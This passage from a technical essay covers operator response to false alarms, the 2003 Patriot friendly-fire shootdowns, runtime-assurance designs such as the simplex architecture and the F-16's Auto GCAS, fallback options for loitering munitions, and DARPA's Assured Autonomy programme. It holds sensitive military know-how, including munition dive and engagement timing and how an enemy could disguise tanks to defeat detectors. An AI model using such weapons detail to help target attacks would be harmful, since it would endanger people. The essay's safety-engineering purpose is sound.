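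Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% at the same miss rate would raise that share to about 65%, but this requires a better detector, because raising the threshold on the existing one also removes true alerts. The table shows both options, assuming the scores of listed and unlisted vehicles follow bell curves of equal width.

| | Original | Same detector, higher threshold | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
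| False alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 36% | 10% |
| True alerts an hour | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| False alerts an hour | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 15% | 56% | 65% |
| Unlisted vehicles missed in ten hours | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The original detector needs an AUROC of 0.98, and the better one needs 0.997. The detectors described earlier reached only about 0.8 on near-OOD photographs from ImageNet.

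The share of true alerts also depends on where the drone is. If it moves to a town where 5% of vehicles are unlisted, the original detector will produce 9 true and 9.5 false alerts an hour, so nearly half will be true. An operator who learned to dismiss alerts over the desert may keep doing so over the town.

Twelve alerts an hour is not much work, since checking them takes about 140 seconds in total if each takes 12 seconds. The bigger risk is that the operator stops taking the alerts seriously, because about six in seven are false.

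### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means acting on an alarm, and reliance, which means trusting the absence of an alarm and doing other work. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. In the first example, 15% of alerts are true, but 99.9% of the vehicles without an alert are listed types. An ideal operator would therefore check every alert carefully and spend no time searching the rest.

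Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that people don't behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to correct a drifting ball while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms that were respectively perfect, prone to false alarms and prone to misses. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

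| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Failures missed by the alarm | Students' sensitivity | Seconds to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Sensitivity measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, with 0 meaning guesswork. The response times cover failures that set off an alarm or, for the group without an alarm, the matching trials.

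The false-alarm-prone aid flagged every failure, but the students who had it detected failures less well than those with no aid. The difference was about 1.6 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistic. They also took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as the group with the perfect aid, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. They eventually agreed with 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones.

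False alarms reduced reliance too. Even while the alarm was silent, these students handled the joystick worse than the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and Wickens had seen signs of this in an earlier study with other colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues, eye tracking in that experiment showed that frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

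Each group had about eight students, so the true effects could be much smaller. On the other hand, 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm-prone group were true, compared with 15% of the drone's.

Chen and Terrence (2008), *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, found that the harm from false alarms and misses depends on the operator. Each participant acted as the gunner of a simulated armoured vehicle while also running a ground robot and handling communications. A vibrating device and a red dot on the screen indicated the direction of hostile targets, with either frequent false alarms or frequent misses. False alarms did more harm to participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, while misses did more harm to those who rated themselves poor at it.

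Chen and Terrence also cite a review that found that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid. That figure is easy to misapply because reliability normally counts correct silences as well as correct alarms. The original drone detector, for example, is 95% reliable even though 85% of its alerts are false. The limit also varies with the task. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, people searched for military targets in a drone simulator, and an aid that was 60% reliable still helped them, perhaps because the search was very difficult. But when the experimenters directed attention to an aid that was prone to false alarms, performance got worse.

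Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. They found that 47% of the warnings were false. Controllers at facilities with more false warnings did not miss or delay more responses to true ones, although five facilities are few for such a comparison. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded.

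That last finding may explain the difference from the laboratory. A controller already watches the aircraft, so the warning often confirms what they know. A drone operator who follows one video feed closely is in a similar position, but an operator with ten feeds may learn of a vehicle only from the alert. The controllers' record also doesn't show what happens when true warnings are very rare. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that a system in West Africa issued 315 such warnings in 11 months, and that experts judged 313 of them false.

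### One operator and several vehicles

If one operator handles alerts from ten drones like the one in the first example, their combined 117 alerts an hour will take up 39% of the operator's time. If the alerts arrive at random, some will overlap, and about 30% will wait more than four seconds before the operator gets to them. The loitering munition in the earlier example had four seconds to spare in its dive after allowing 12 seconds for the operator's answer. If the ten drones were munitions like that one, the operator would be idle for most of the hour but would still answer at least three alerts in ten too late.

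This calculation assumes that the operator understands each situation immediately. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* simulated how many drones one person could control, and included the time that drones wait while the operator reorients, deals with other drones or fails to notice that one needs help. Including this time lowered the predicted number by up to 67%, which would reduce 12 drones to four. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation.

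Alerts can also distract an operator from objects that have no alert. Chen and Terrence describe one of their earlier experiments, in which reliable cues to hostile targets improved gunners' performance at both gunnery and their other tasks. But with the cues, the gunners noticed significantly fewer neutral targets, which were not cued. An operator who looks mainly at flagged vehicles may likewise overlook a fire engine that the detector missed. Testers can measure this in a trial by placing unflagged fire engines in the scene and counting how many the operator reports.

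The kind of error still matters when software helps an operator manage several robots. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, one person managed four ground robots with help from a planning program whose advice was 60% or 90% reliable. Whether the program was prone to false alarms or misses affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. A programme office should therefore ask for results at the number of vehicles each operator will control. A trial with one drone and an attentive operator will tend to make the alerts look more useful than they will be in service.

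### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three crew members. The Patriot classified objects by programmed criteria, such as flight profile and whether they answered an electronic identification signal. Although neither shootdown involved a novelty detector, both show how trained crews responded to a confident but wrong classification when they had little time and little other information.

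On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for it. The object was the British Tornado described earlier. The crew requested identification, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have checked a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

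The inquiry listed these problems as contributing factors, along with the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, aircraft route planning and misleading instructions to aircrew. It also criticised the training for focusing on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or false alarms. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew and attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

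The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April near Karbala. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported the jet as a missile, and the command centre then classified its track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile heading towards it. Central Command found that the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. But the batteries used the same kind of equipment, so their agreement was only weak evidence of a missile. The same problem would apply to two drones running copies of one network.

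Accounts differ on the order to fire. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that they could take a second look before firing. In his account, when radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

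If Hawley's version is right, the commanders had added a safeguard that depended on everyone remembering which mode the system was in. A Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share enough information about what was in the sky. The Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A classifier that recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile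 would have reported about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, but Hawley is less confident that operators can provide it. He argues that people are very poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in when it fails, and he quotes an Army general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also thinks that some attacks, such as a large salvo of ballistic missiles, require a high level of automation. The two positions are compatible if operators get enough practice with difficult cases. But an Army briefing said that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire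 problems* (2003).

Hawley reports that training has since improved. Crews practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classifications. But similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

A novelty detector might not have saved the Tornado. The aircraft's descent met the criteria for a missile, so a detector trained on examples that fit those criteria could have scored it as familiar. The more useful lesson is that the missing identification reply was consistent with both an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed, but the symbol on the display represented only the missile.

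Such incidents still happen despite better equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a carrier it was accompanying and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause.

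### Designing the alert

The most effective way to prevent flooding is to alert once per track. Averaging a vehicle's scores over 30 frames, for example, filters out brief flickers but delays the alert by about a second. Brief alerts are common in other alarm systems. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that many alerts were very brief and that controllers did not respond to most alerts.

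If the tracker loses a vehicle behind buildings and starts a new track each time the vehicle reappears, one listed tank may set off several false alerts. The software should therefore try to match new tracks to old ones and keep a record of what the operator decided.

Some causes of alerts affect every track at once. If the drone flies from desert to forest and the detector's false alarm rate rises to 30%, the operator will get 59 false alerts an hour about individual vehicles. A single message that the background has become unfamiliar would be more accurate and much easier to act on.

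Developers can also suppress alerts that would make no difference. The drone in the earlier specification ignores trucks, so an unlisted vehicle labelled as a ZIL-131 truck needs no alert. Suppose the classifier labels 20 of the 198 listed vehicles and one of the two unlisted ones as a T-72 or BMP-2, and only these can trigger alerts. If the detector's error rates are the same for these vehicles as for the others, it will produce 1.0 false and 0.9 true alerts an hour. The share of true alerts rises from 15% to 47% with the same detector and threshold. The system could still log alerts about vehicles labelled as trucks for later study.

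Grading alerts by how likely they are to be true has weaker support. With the detector in the first table, 56% of alerts above the higher threshold would be true, compared with 6% of the remaining nine or so an hour. Showing the two groups differently lets the operator see which to check first. But when Colcombe compared two-stage and three-stage alarms in a dissertation on traffic-conflict warnings, the extra stage did not offset the harm that a lower threshold did to people's other work.

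Flags can also be graded by urgency, meaning the time left to act. A flag on a vehicle that a munition is diving towards should interrupt the operator, while a flag on a parked vehicle can wait in a list. Colcombe found that sounds drew attention to the alarm quickly but at the expense of the other task, so developers should reserve sounds for flags that need an answer within seconds.

Showing operators why an input was flagged could help them check it faster. An alert from a design-domain monitor could read "height 62 m, limit 50 m". A nearest-neighbour detector can display the closest training images beside the new one, so the operator can see, for example, that a vehicle classified as a T-72 has a ladder on its roof. Other scores are harder to explain, and a number such as 0.93 on its own gives an operator nothing to check.

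The experiments above don't establish how much such reasons help. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, the alarm was a synthetic voice that said "one", and the students had to work out the rest from a gauge that was hard to read. A clearer gauge might have made each false alarm less disruptive, but the study did not test that. The reason shown can also mislead the operator. If the screen shows "T-72, 99%" in large letters above the image, the operator may accept the label as the Patriot crew accepted the missile symbol. It would be safer to show the image and the flag first, and the classifier's confidence only on request.

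If nobody answers an alert, the munition should break off by default, in line with the stop-or-ask rule in Directive 3000.09. In the first example, where 15% of alerts concern unlisted vehicles, this default would let a listed vehicle escape in 85 of every 100 unanswered alerts. In the other 15, a munition that continued by default might hit an unlisted vehicle such as a fire engine.

The operator's controls should make this default hard to override by accident. Approval of a target should expire after a few seconds, and no command that prepares a weapon should also release it. The screen should show the time remaining and what the munition will do if the operator does nothing.

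Holding fire is also risky, especially in air defence. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the order effectively put the Patriots out of action. He considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

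## Connecting a flag to a safe fallback

The usual way to make a platform respond safely to a flag is runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from a function that engineers can't fully verify to one they can. Runtime assurance has kept F-16s from flying into the ground, a danger that software can predict from position, speed and a map. Choosing the wrong target is harder to guard against, because the danger depends on what the vehicle ahead is, and a weapon has no verified classifier to switch to.

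### How the simplex architecture works

The simplex architecture is a widely used form of runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating software on running systems. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, steers the platform most of the time. A backup controller does something simple, such as braking. A monitor tracks the platform's state, and decision logic selects which controller's commands to carry out.

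*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led by a US Air Force researcher, distinguishes being safe from not having broken a rule yet. A car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the platform in its safe set, the states from which the backup controller can prevent it from ever breaking a rule.

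For an unmanned ground vehicle approaching a wall, the safe set has a simple formula. If the vehicle can brake at *a* metres per second squared and the wall is *d* metres away, its speed must not exceed √(2*ad*). With *a* = 5 and *d* = 40, the limit is 20 metres a second. At each time step, the decision logic does the following:

1. It takes the advanced controller's proposed command.
2. It predicts the vehicle's state one step later under that command.
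3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, it passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's command.

The logic accepts only commands that keep the vehicle in the safe set, and braking always keeps it there, so a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it. This argument holds for any advanced controller, so developers can retrain the neural network without repeating the proof. But the proof depends on the model of the brakes. If ice cut the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the speed limit would be 9 metres per second, and a monitor designed for dry ground would switch to braking too late.

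Few platforms have a safe set this simple. The alternative is to simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the resulting path stays within all limits and ends in a state the platform can maintain, such as parked or flying a loiter circle. This requires more onboard computing, and the simulation becomes less reliable as the path gets longer.

### Detecting, switching and recovering in time

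The limit of 20 metres a second assumes that the vehicle brakes at once. In practice the fallback works only if

T_detect + T_switch + T_recover < T_hazard

where T_hazard is the time until the platform would reach the hazard, allowing for any slowing or turning during the recovery.

Suppose the vehicle's camera can first make out an obstacle at 40 metres, the detector takes 0.8 seconds to flag it, and switching to the fallback takes another 0.1 seconds. At 16 metres a second, the vehicle covers 14.4 metres before it starts to brake and 25.6 metres while braking, using all 40. If the detector waited for more frames and took 2 seconds, the highest speed at which the vehicle could stop in time would fall to 12 metres a second. A slower detector therefore requires a slower vehicle or a sensor with a longer range.

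The monitor also needs a margin for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it, based on the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of a time step. At 16 metres a second with ten checks a second, the margin is 1.6 metres.

The civil standard ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the time needed to choose and start the fallback. If the fallback depends on an operator's reply, the reply time should be included too.

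### Switching back

If control returns to the advanced controller as soon as the danger passes, it may take the platform straight back towards the limit. The platform then switches rapidly between modes, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators and interrupt other equipment.

One remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. For example, a platform might enter its fallback when the novelty score rises above 0.8 and leave it only when the score drops below 0.6. Another remedy is latching, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed delay or an operator's approval.

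Developers can also make the transition gradual. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes such mixtures as hard to verify because control shifts continuously between the controllers. A safety filter instead picks the safe command closest to the advanced controller's command. Hobbs and colleagues say that this eliminates chatter, but the 2026 paper reports chatter in these filters too. Neither method helps much with a decision to attack, because an attack can't be partly carried out.

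Latching is the better choice for that decision. Suppose a detector flags a fire engine in 90% of frames, independently in each frame. A munition that resumed its attack whenever the flag disappeared would have a 96% chance of resuming within 30 frames, or one second of video. Latching onto a flag from a single frame would be just as bad. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, munitions that broke off permanently at the first flag would abandon 99% of 16-second dives at real tanks. Real frames are correlated, so both figures overstate the problem, but the munition should still latch onto a flag based on the whole track.

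The novelty score is also a poor guide to when the attack may resume. Once the munition has pulled up, its camera may show only sky or familiar ground, which lowers the score even though nobody has identified the vehicle. A better condition for resuming is an operator's approval, or a second pass from another angle that produces no flag for the same vehicle.

### The F-16's ground collision system

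The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows how well a fallback can work when software can calculate the danger. The pilot acts as the advanced controller. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path enters that buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

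In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The developers ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering with the pilot as their second, and preventing collisions as their third. For example, the system must not start a recovery during refuelling or landing, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. This ranking is consistent with what one pilot told researchers, that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

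To define needless intervention, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They then defined a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. At 400 knots, the aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

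Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. These crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths. A count of saves can't confirm the 98%, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. It also leaves out any needless fly-ups.

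The test record is also strong. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent, that would support a failure rate below 0.2% with 95% confidence.

A novelty detector can't easily match this evidence, because Auto GCAS monitors a physical boundary. Auto GCAS needs only the aircraft's position, motion and performance and the shape of the ground, regardless of whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target. A recovery over one hill is therefore good evidence that it will recover over the next. A novelty detector has no map of all the objects it might meet, so success with a bus is much weaker evidence that it will succeed with a fire engine.

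Adding such a system to an old aircraft can be difficult. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that an upgrade of 139 older Taiwanese F-16s left out Auto GCAS because their analogue flight controls would need new wiring, structural work and a special computer. The older jets may not all have the system until 2028. One of Taiwan's F-16s went missing on a night flight in January 2026, after its pilot reported a fault that hid his flight path and altitude. A novelty detector on an old weapon could face the same obstacle if the software cannot command the weapon to break off.

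### The civil standard and Air Force research

ASTM wrote F3269 for unmanned aircraft with functions, including machine learning, that have not gone through accepted aviation design checks. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes applying the 2017 edition to a neural network that taxis an aircraft.

Under the standard, four verified parts surround the unverified function. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold set inside the true safety limit. A switch passes on commands from only one source at a time, and a recovery function provides the fallback. The standard recommends stating an acceptable false alarm rate in the system's specification and warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poor function.

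Under F3269, an aircraft may use the system only within its coverage, meaning conditions in which both the monitor has been shown to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function has been shown to work. A learned novelty detector fits this scheme badly because no developer can show in advance that it will flag every unlisted vehicle. The input manager can confirm that a novelty score is a number in the expected range, but not that it is correct.

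A developer can still connect the detector so that it can request a fallback but never authorise an attack. A separate, verified monitor then checks that the break-off path will not hit a hill or leave the assigned area. If the detector raises a false alarm, the munition loses a target but remains under safe control. If the detector fails to flag a fire engine, no verified component will correct the mistake.

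F3269 is also meant to let developers upgrade the unverified function without repeating much of the aircraft's approval process. That benefit is smaller if the novelty detector uses the classifier's features, because retraining the classifier also changes the novelty scores.

Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways to extend the simplex design to learned controllers. The safety mechanism can run while a network learns by trial and error, so that its errors don't crash the platform. The backup can also be a neural network, provided that the platform stores the last path it verified as safe and follows that path if the network fails to produce a new safe one. A munition could likewise carry an up-to-date break-off path throughout its dive.

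Hobbs and colleagues also describe monitors at several levels, from keeping the aircraft stable to checking its mission plan. A novelty flag about a target belongs at the mission level, while the path away from that target belongs at the guidance level. When two dangers arise together, one design they describe deals with the more critical one first, as a pilot would, so an aircraft avoiding a hill might cross a geofence. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but they say it costs much more and takes longer to build.

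### What a weapon can fall back to

When a ground vehicle's neural network fails, simple braking software can still control the vehicle. A munition has no similar backup for recognizing targets, because a simple, verified program that could tell a T-72 from every other vehicle would make the neural network unnecessary. The fallback is therefore usually to abort the attack.

| Fallback | What it requires | Main weakness |
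|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | A lock on the trigger or launcher | Leaves people unprotected if the threat is real |
| Break off | Enough height and distance, and a clear path | Impossible too late in the dive |
| Loiter | Fuel and safe airspace | Makes the drone easier to find and shoot down |
| Return | Navigation and fuel | Can lead the enemy to the launch site; some munitions can't land |
| Simpler sensor mode | A second sensor or a less specific label | Gives too little information to justify an attack |

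A drone can loiter safely only while it has enough fuel to get home. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in the state of a simulated spacecraft, and a drone's developer should do the same. If a drone can fly for 40 minutes, is 10 minutes from home and keeps 5 minutes of fuel in reserve, it must head back within 25 minutes of takeoff, even if the operator hasn't answered.

The simpler sensor mode suits unarmed platforms. A surveillance drone can report "vehicle, type unknown" with an image, or stop labelling and send only video. On a weapon, this mode can be more dangerous than the one it replaces. A munition that switched from its camera to homing in on engine heat would still attack, but with less information to tell a tank from a fire engine.

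### A jammed link

If jamming cuts off the operator after a flag, the munition can only terminate the engagement under the stop-or-ask rule in Directive 3000.09. It might loiter for two minutes in case the link returns, then fly home or to an empty site chosen before launch. A commander who wants attacks to continue despite flags, for example in an area known to be empty of civilians, should set that rule before launch.

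The same jammer may block satellite navigation, which rules out some fallbacks. F3269 requires a priority order when several are available, so the platform can choose one that still works. Without a satellite signal, a drone can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error grows over time. The drone should therefore leave early and stay farther from the edges of its assigned area.

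A munition also needs to respond to broken equipment differently from the F-16. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. This makes sense because the pilot is usually flying safely and a false recovery could cause a crash. If a check stops working while a munition is diving at a vehicle it identified by itself, the munition has lost a safeguard against hitting the wrong target and should break off.

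### The last seconds of a dive

The loitering munition in the earlier example dives at 50 metres a second and can't pull out of its dive within 200 metres of the target, but it may still be able to turn aside. If it can turn at about 2g, it needs just under two seconds, or about 80 metres of its approach, to land 30 metres to one side. Between 200 and 80 metres from the target, it could therefore fall back to hitting empty ground. If the detector and the switch to the fallback together take half a second, the munition has to start checking the decisive image at least 105 metres from the target.

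This works only if the ground beside the target is empty and the warhead's effects don't reach 30 metres. The munition could choose an empty spot before it dives and approach from a direction that keeps the spot within reach for as long as possible. If its fuze allows, it could also disarm the warhead, although the impact could still kill someone.

Inside 80 metres, a flag can change very little. Developers can make these late flags rarer by having the munition take a close look at the vehicle before it commits. A slower or shallower dive would allow more time but would also give the enemy longer to shoot the munition down.

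### When holding fire is the greater danger

Hobbs and colleagues note that false alarms are acceptable for an elevator door because people can nearly always take the stairs. A ship's crew has no such alternative when a missile is seconds away, so holding fire isn't a safe fallback.

The flag can still affect how the crew uses the time before it has to fire. Suppose the ship detects an object 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. An interceptor takes 3 seconds to launch, flies at 600 metres a second and must hit the object at least 1.5 kilometres from the ship. The crew has to order the launch by the time the object is 3.15 kilometres away, which leaves about 39 seconds, or 31 if the crew wants time for a second shot. The crew could be justified in firing at once if the object is identified as a missile and not flagged. If it is flagged, the crew could use the time until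 the deadline to request identification, check another sensor and call nearby ships.

Like Auto GCAS, this approach waits until a response is nearly due. Software can calculate the deadline and predict whether the object will come close enough to do damage. If the object will pass well clear, the ship can hold fire whatever the object is. But the approach doesn't settle what to do if the crew still can't identify an incoming object by the deadline. The commander should decide that beforehand, and might reasonably choose to fire when alone at sea and to hold fire beside a busy airport.

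Reverting to older, simpler rules can also be unsafe. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado used programmed criteria rather than a neural network, and the criteria were too broad.

### An enemy who provokes flags

An enemy who learns that munitions break off attacks on unfamiliar vehicles can try to make its tanks look unfamiliar. Odd-shaped frames, nets or bright panels might be enough, and they would probably cost far less than the munitions they turned away. If such additions raised the share of tanks that the detector flags from 10% to 80%, about two of ten munitions sent against ten tanks would complete their attacks, instead of nine.

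Making the detector less sensitive in response would endanger civilians. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the detector originally missed 5% of unlisted vehicles, raising the threshold until it again flagged only 10% of the tanks would increase the miss rate to 68%. The enemy would gain whether or not the threshold was raised, because the munitions would either spare the tanks or hit more fire engines.

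An operator with a working link can look at the image and approve the attack, so the enemy has a reason to jam the link as well as disguise its tanks. A second sensor is more useful when the link is jammed, because a frame that changes a tank's outline on camera may have less effect on its radar image. Developers can also collect pictures of the disguised tanks and retrain the model, but if buses or trucks carry similar frames, the retrained model may start to accept those vehicles as tanks.

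The choice of fallback can also help the enemy. A drone that always circles at the same height after a flag gives gunners an easy target, and one that flies straight home can reveal where its crew is. Developers can vary the height and route within limits that the verified monitor checks. The drone can send the flagged vehicle's position and image before it leaves, or store them until the link returns, so that people can investigate the vehicle by other means.

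## A complete system: the DARPA Assured Autonomy programme

Assured Autonomy was a DARPA research programme, planned for 2018 to 2022, that connected novelty detectors and other monitors to fallbacks on vehicles that used neural networks. Its teams used badly trained networks and corrupted camera images to test whether the monitors would keep the vehicles safe. The teams reported several successes, including one on a real aircraft, but few error rates.

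### An assurance case that can lapse

Engineers normally use an assurance case to argue that a vehicle is safe. An assurance case is a chain of reasoning from evidence, such as test results, to a claim, such as "the aircraft will stay on the taxiway". Engineers finish it before the vehicle enters service. If the vehicle contains a neural network, new conditions can invalidate the test results without anyone noticing.

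In *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the programme's manager presented a plan to treat such evidence as conditional and have monitors check the conditions while the vehicle operates. The programme's web page, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, calls this continual assurance. Developers give provisional assurance at design time, then keep evaluating it as the system and its surroundings change.

Suppose tests in morning light show that a network keeps an aircraft within 2 metres of the centreline. The system can use those tests to support a claim that the aircraft will stay within 2 metres, but only in similar light. If a monitor detects unfamiliar light, the claim fails unless other evidence supports it, such as a satellite position fix. If the claim fails, the aircraft can slow down or stop.

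Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania proposed using a separate monitor to estimate the probability that each assumption holds, then combining the estimates. For example, a safety argument might need both familiar lighting and accurate satellite navigation. If the monitors put these at 95% and 99%, the chance that both hold is at least 94%. If confidence in the lighting drops to 40%, the combined chance can't exceed 40%, however good the navigation is. These figures depend on the accuracy of the monitors, so an overconfident novelty detector would make the safety argument look stronger than it is.

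Neema also gave illustrative targets. By the third phase, monitoring would take 10% of the system's computing resources, down from 50% in the first. The number of physical trials needed for assurance would fall to a thousandth of the existing 10,000 to 100,000. DARPA's public account of the first phase includes no figures to compare with these targets.

### Tests on three kinds of vehicle

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the first phase, which lasted 18 months.

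| Vehicle | Teams | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft, plus a simulator | Boeing, Collins Aerospace, University of California, Berkeley, and SGT | Follow a centreline and avoid obstacles on the ground | Detected an obstacle and an obscured camera, and responded safely |
| Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center and HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles | Learned software told the ground from obstacles in laser scans better than a baseline system |
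| Autonomous undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman, Vanderbilt University and University of Pennsylvania | Inspect structures on the seabed without a map | Completed the mission with much less time and energy |

The aircraft exercise comes closest to a novelty detector triggering a fallback on real hardware. When an obstacle appeared, the aircraft steered around it. When noise or an obstruction degraded the camera feed, it stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA doesn't say how many times the teams tried this, or how often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily. Neema said the technology needed more work before real-world use, including covering more hazards and handling changes in the environment better.

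### Four monitors on a taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace worked on the taxiing problem with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, using a Boeing test platform. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering follows that estimate. Three monitors calculate the same distance by conventional means, and a fourth checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

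| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted centreline by its edges and pattern | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate | When neither of the others is available |
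| Network confidence | Compares the network's input with its training data | To let the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

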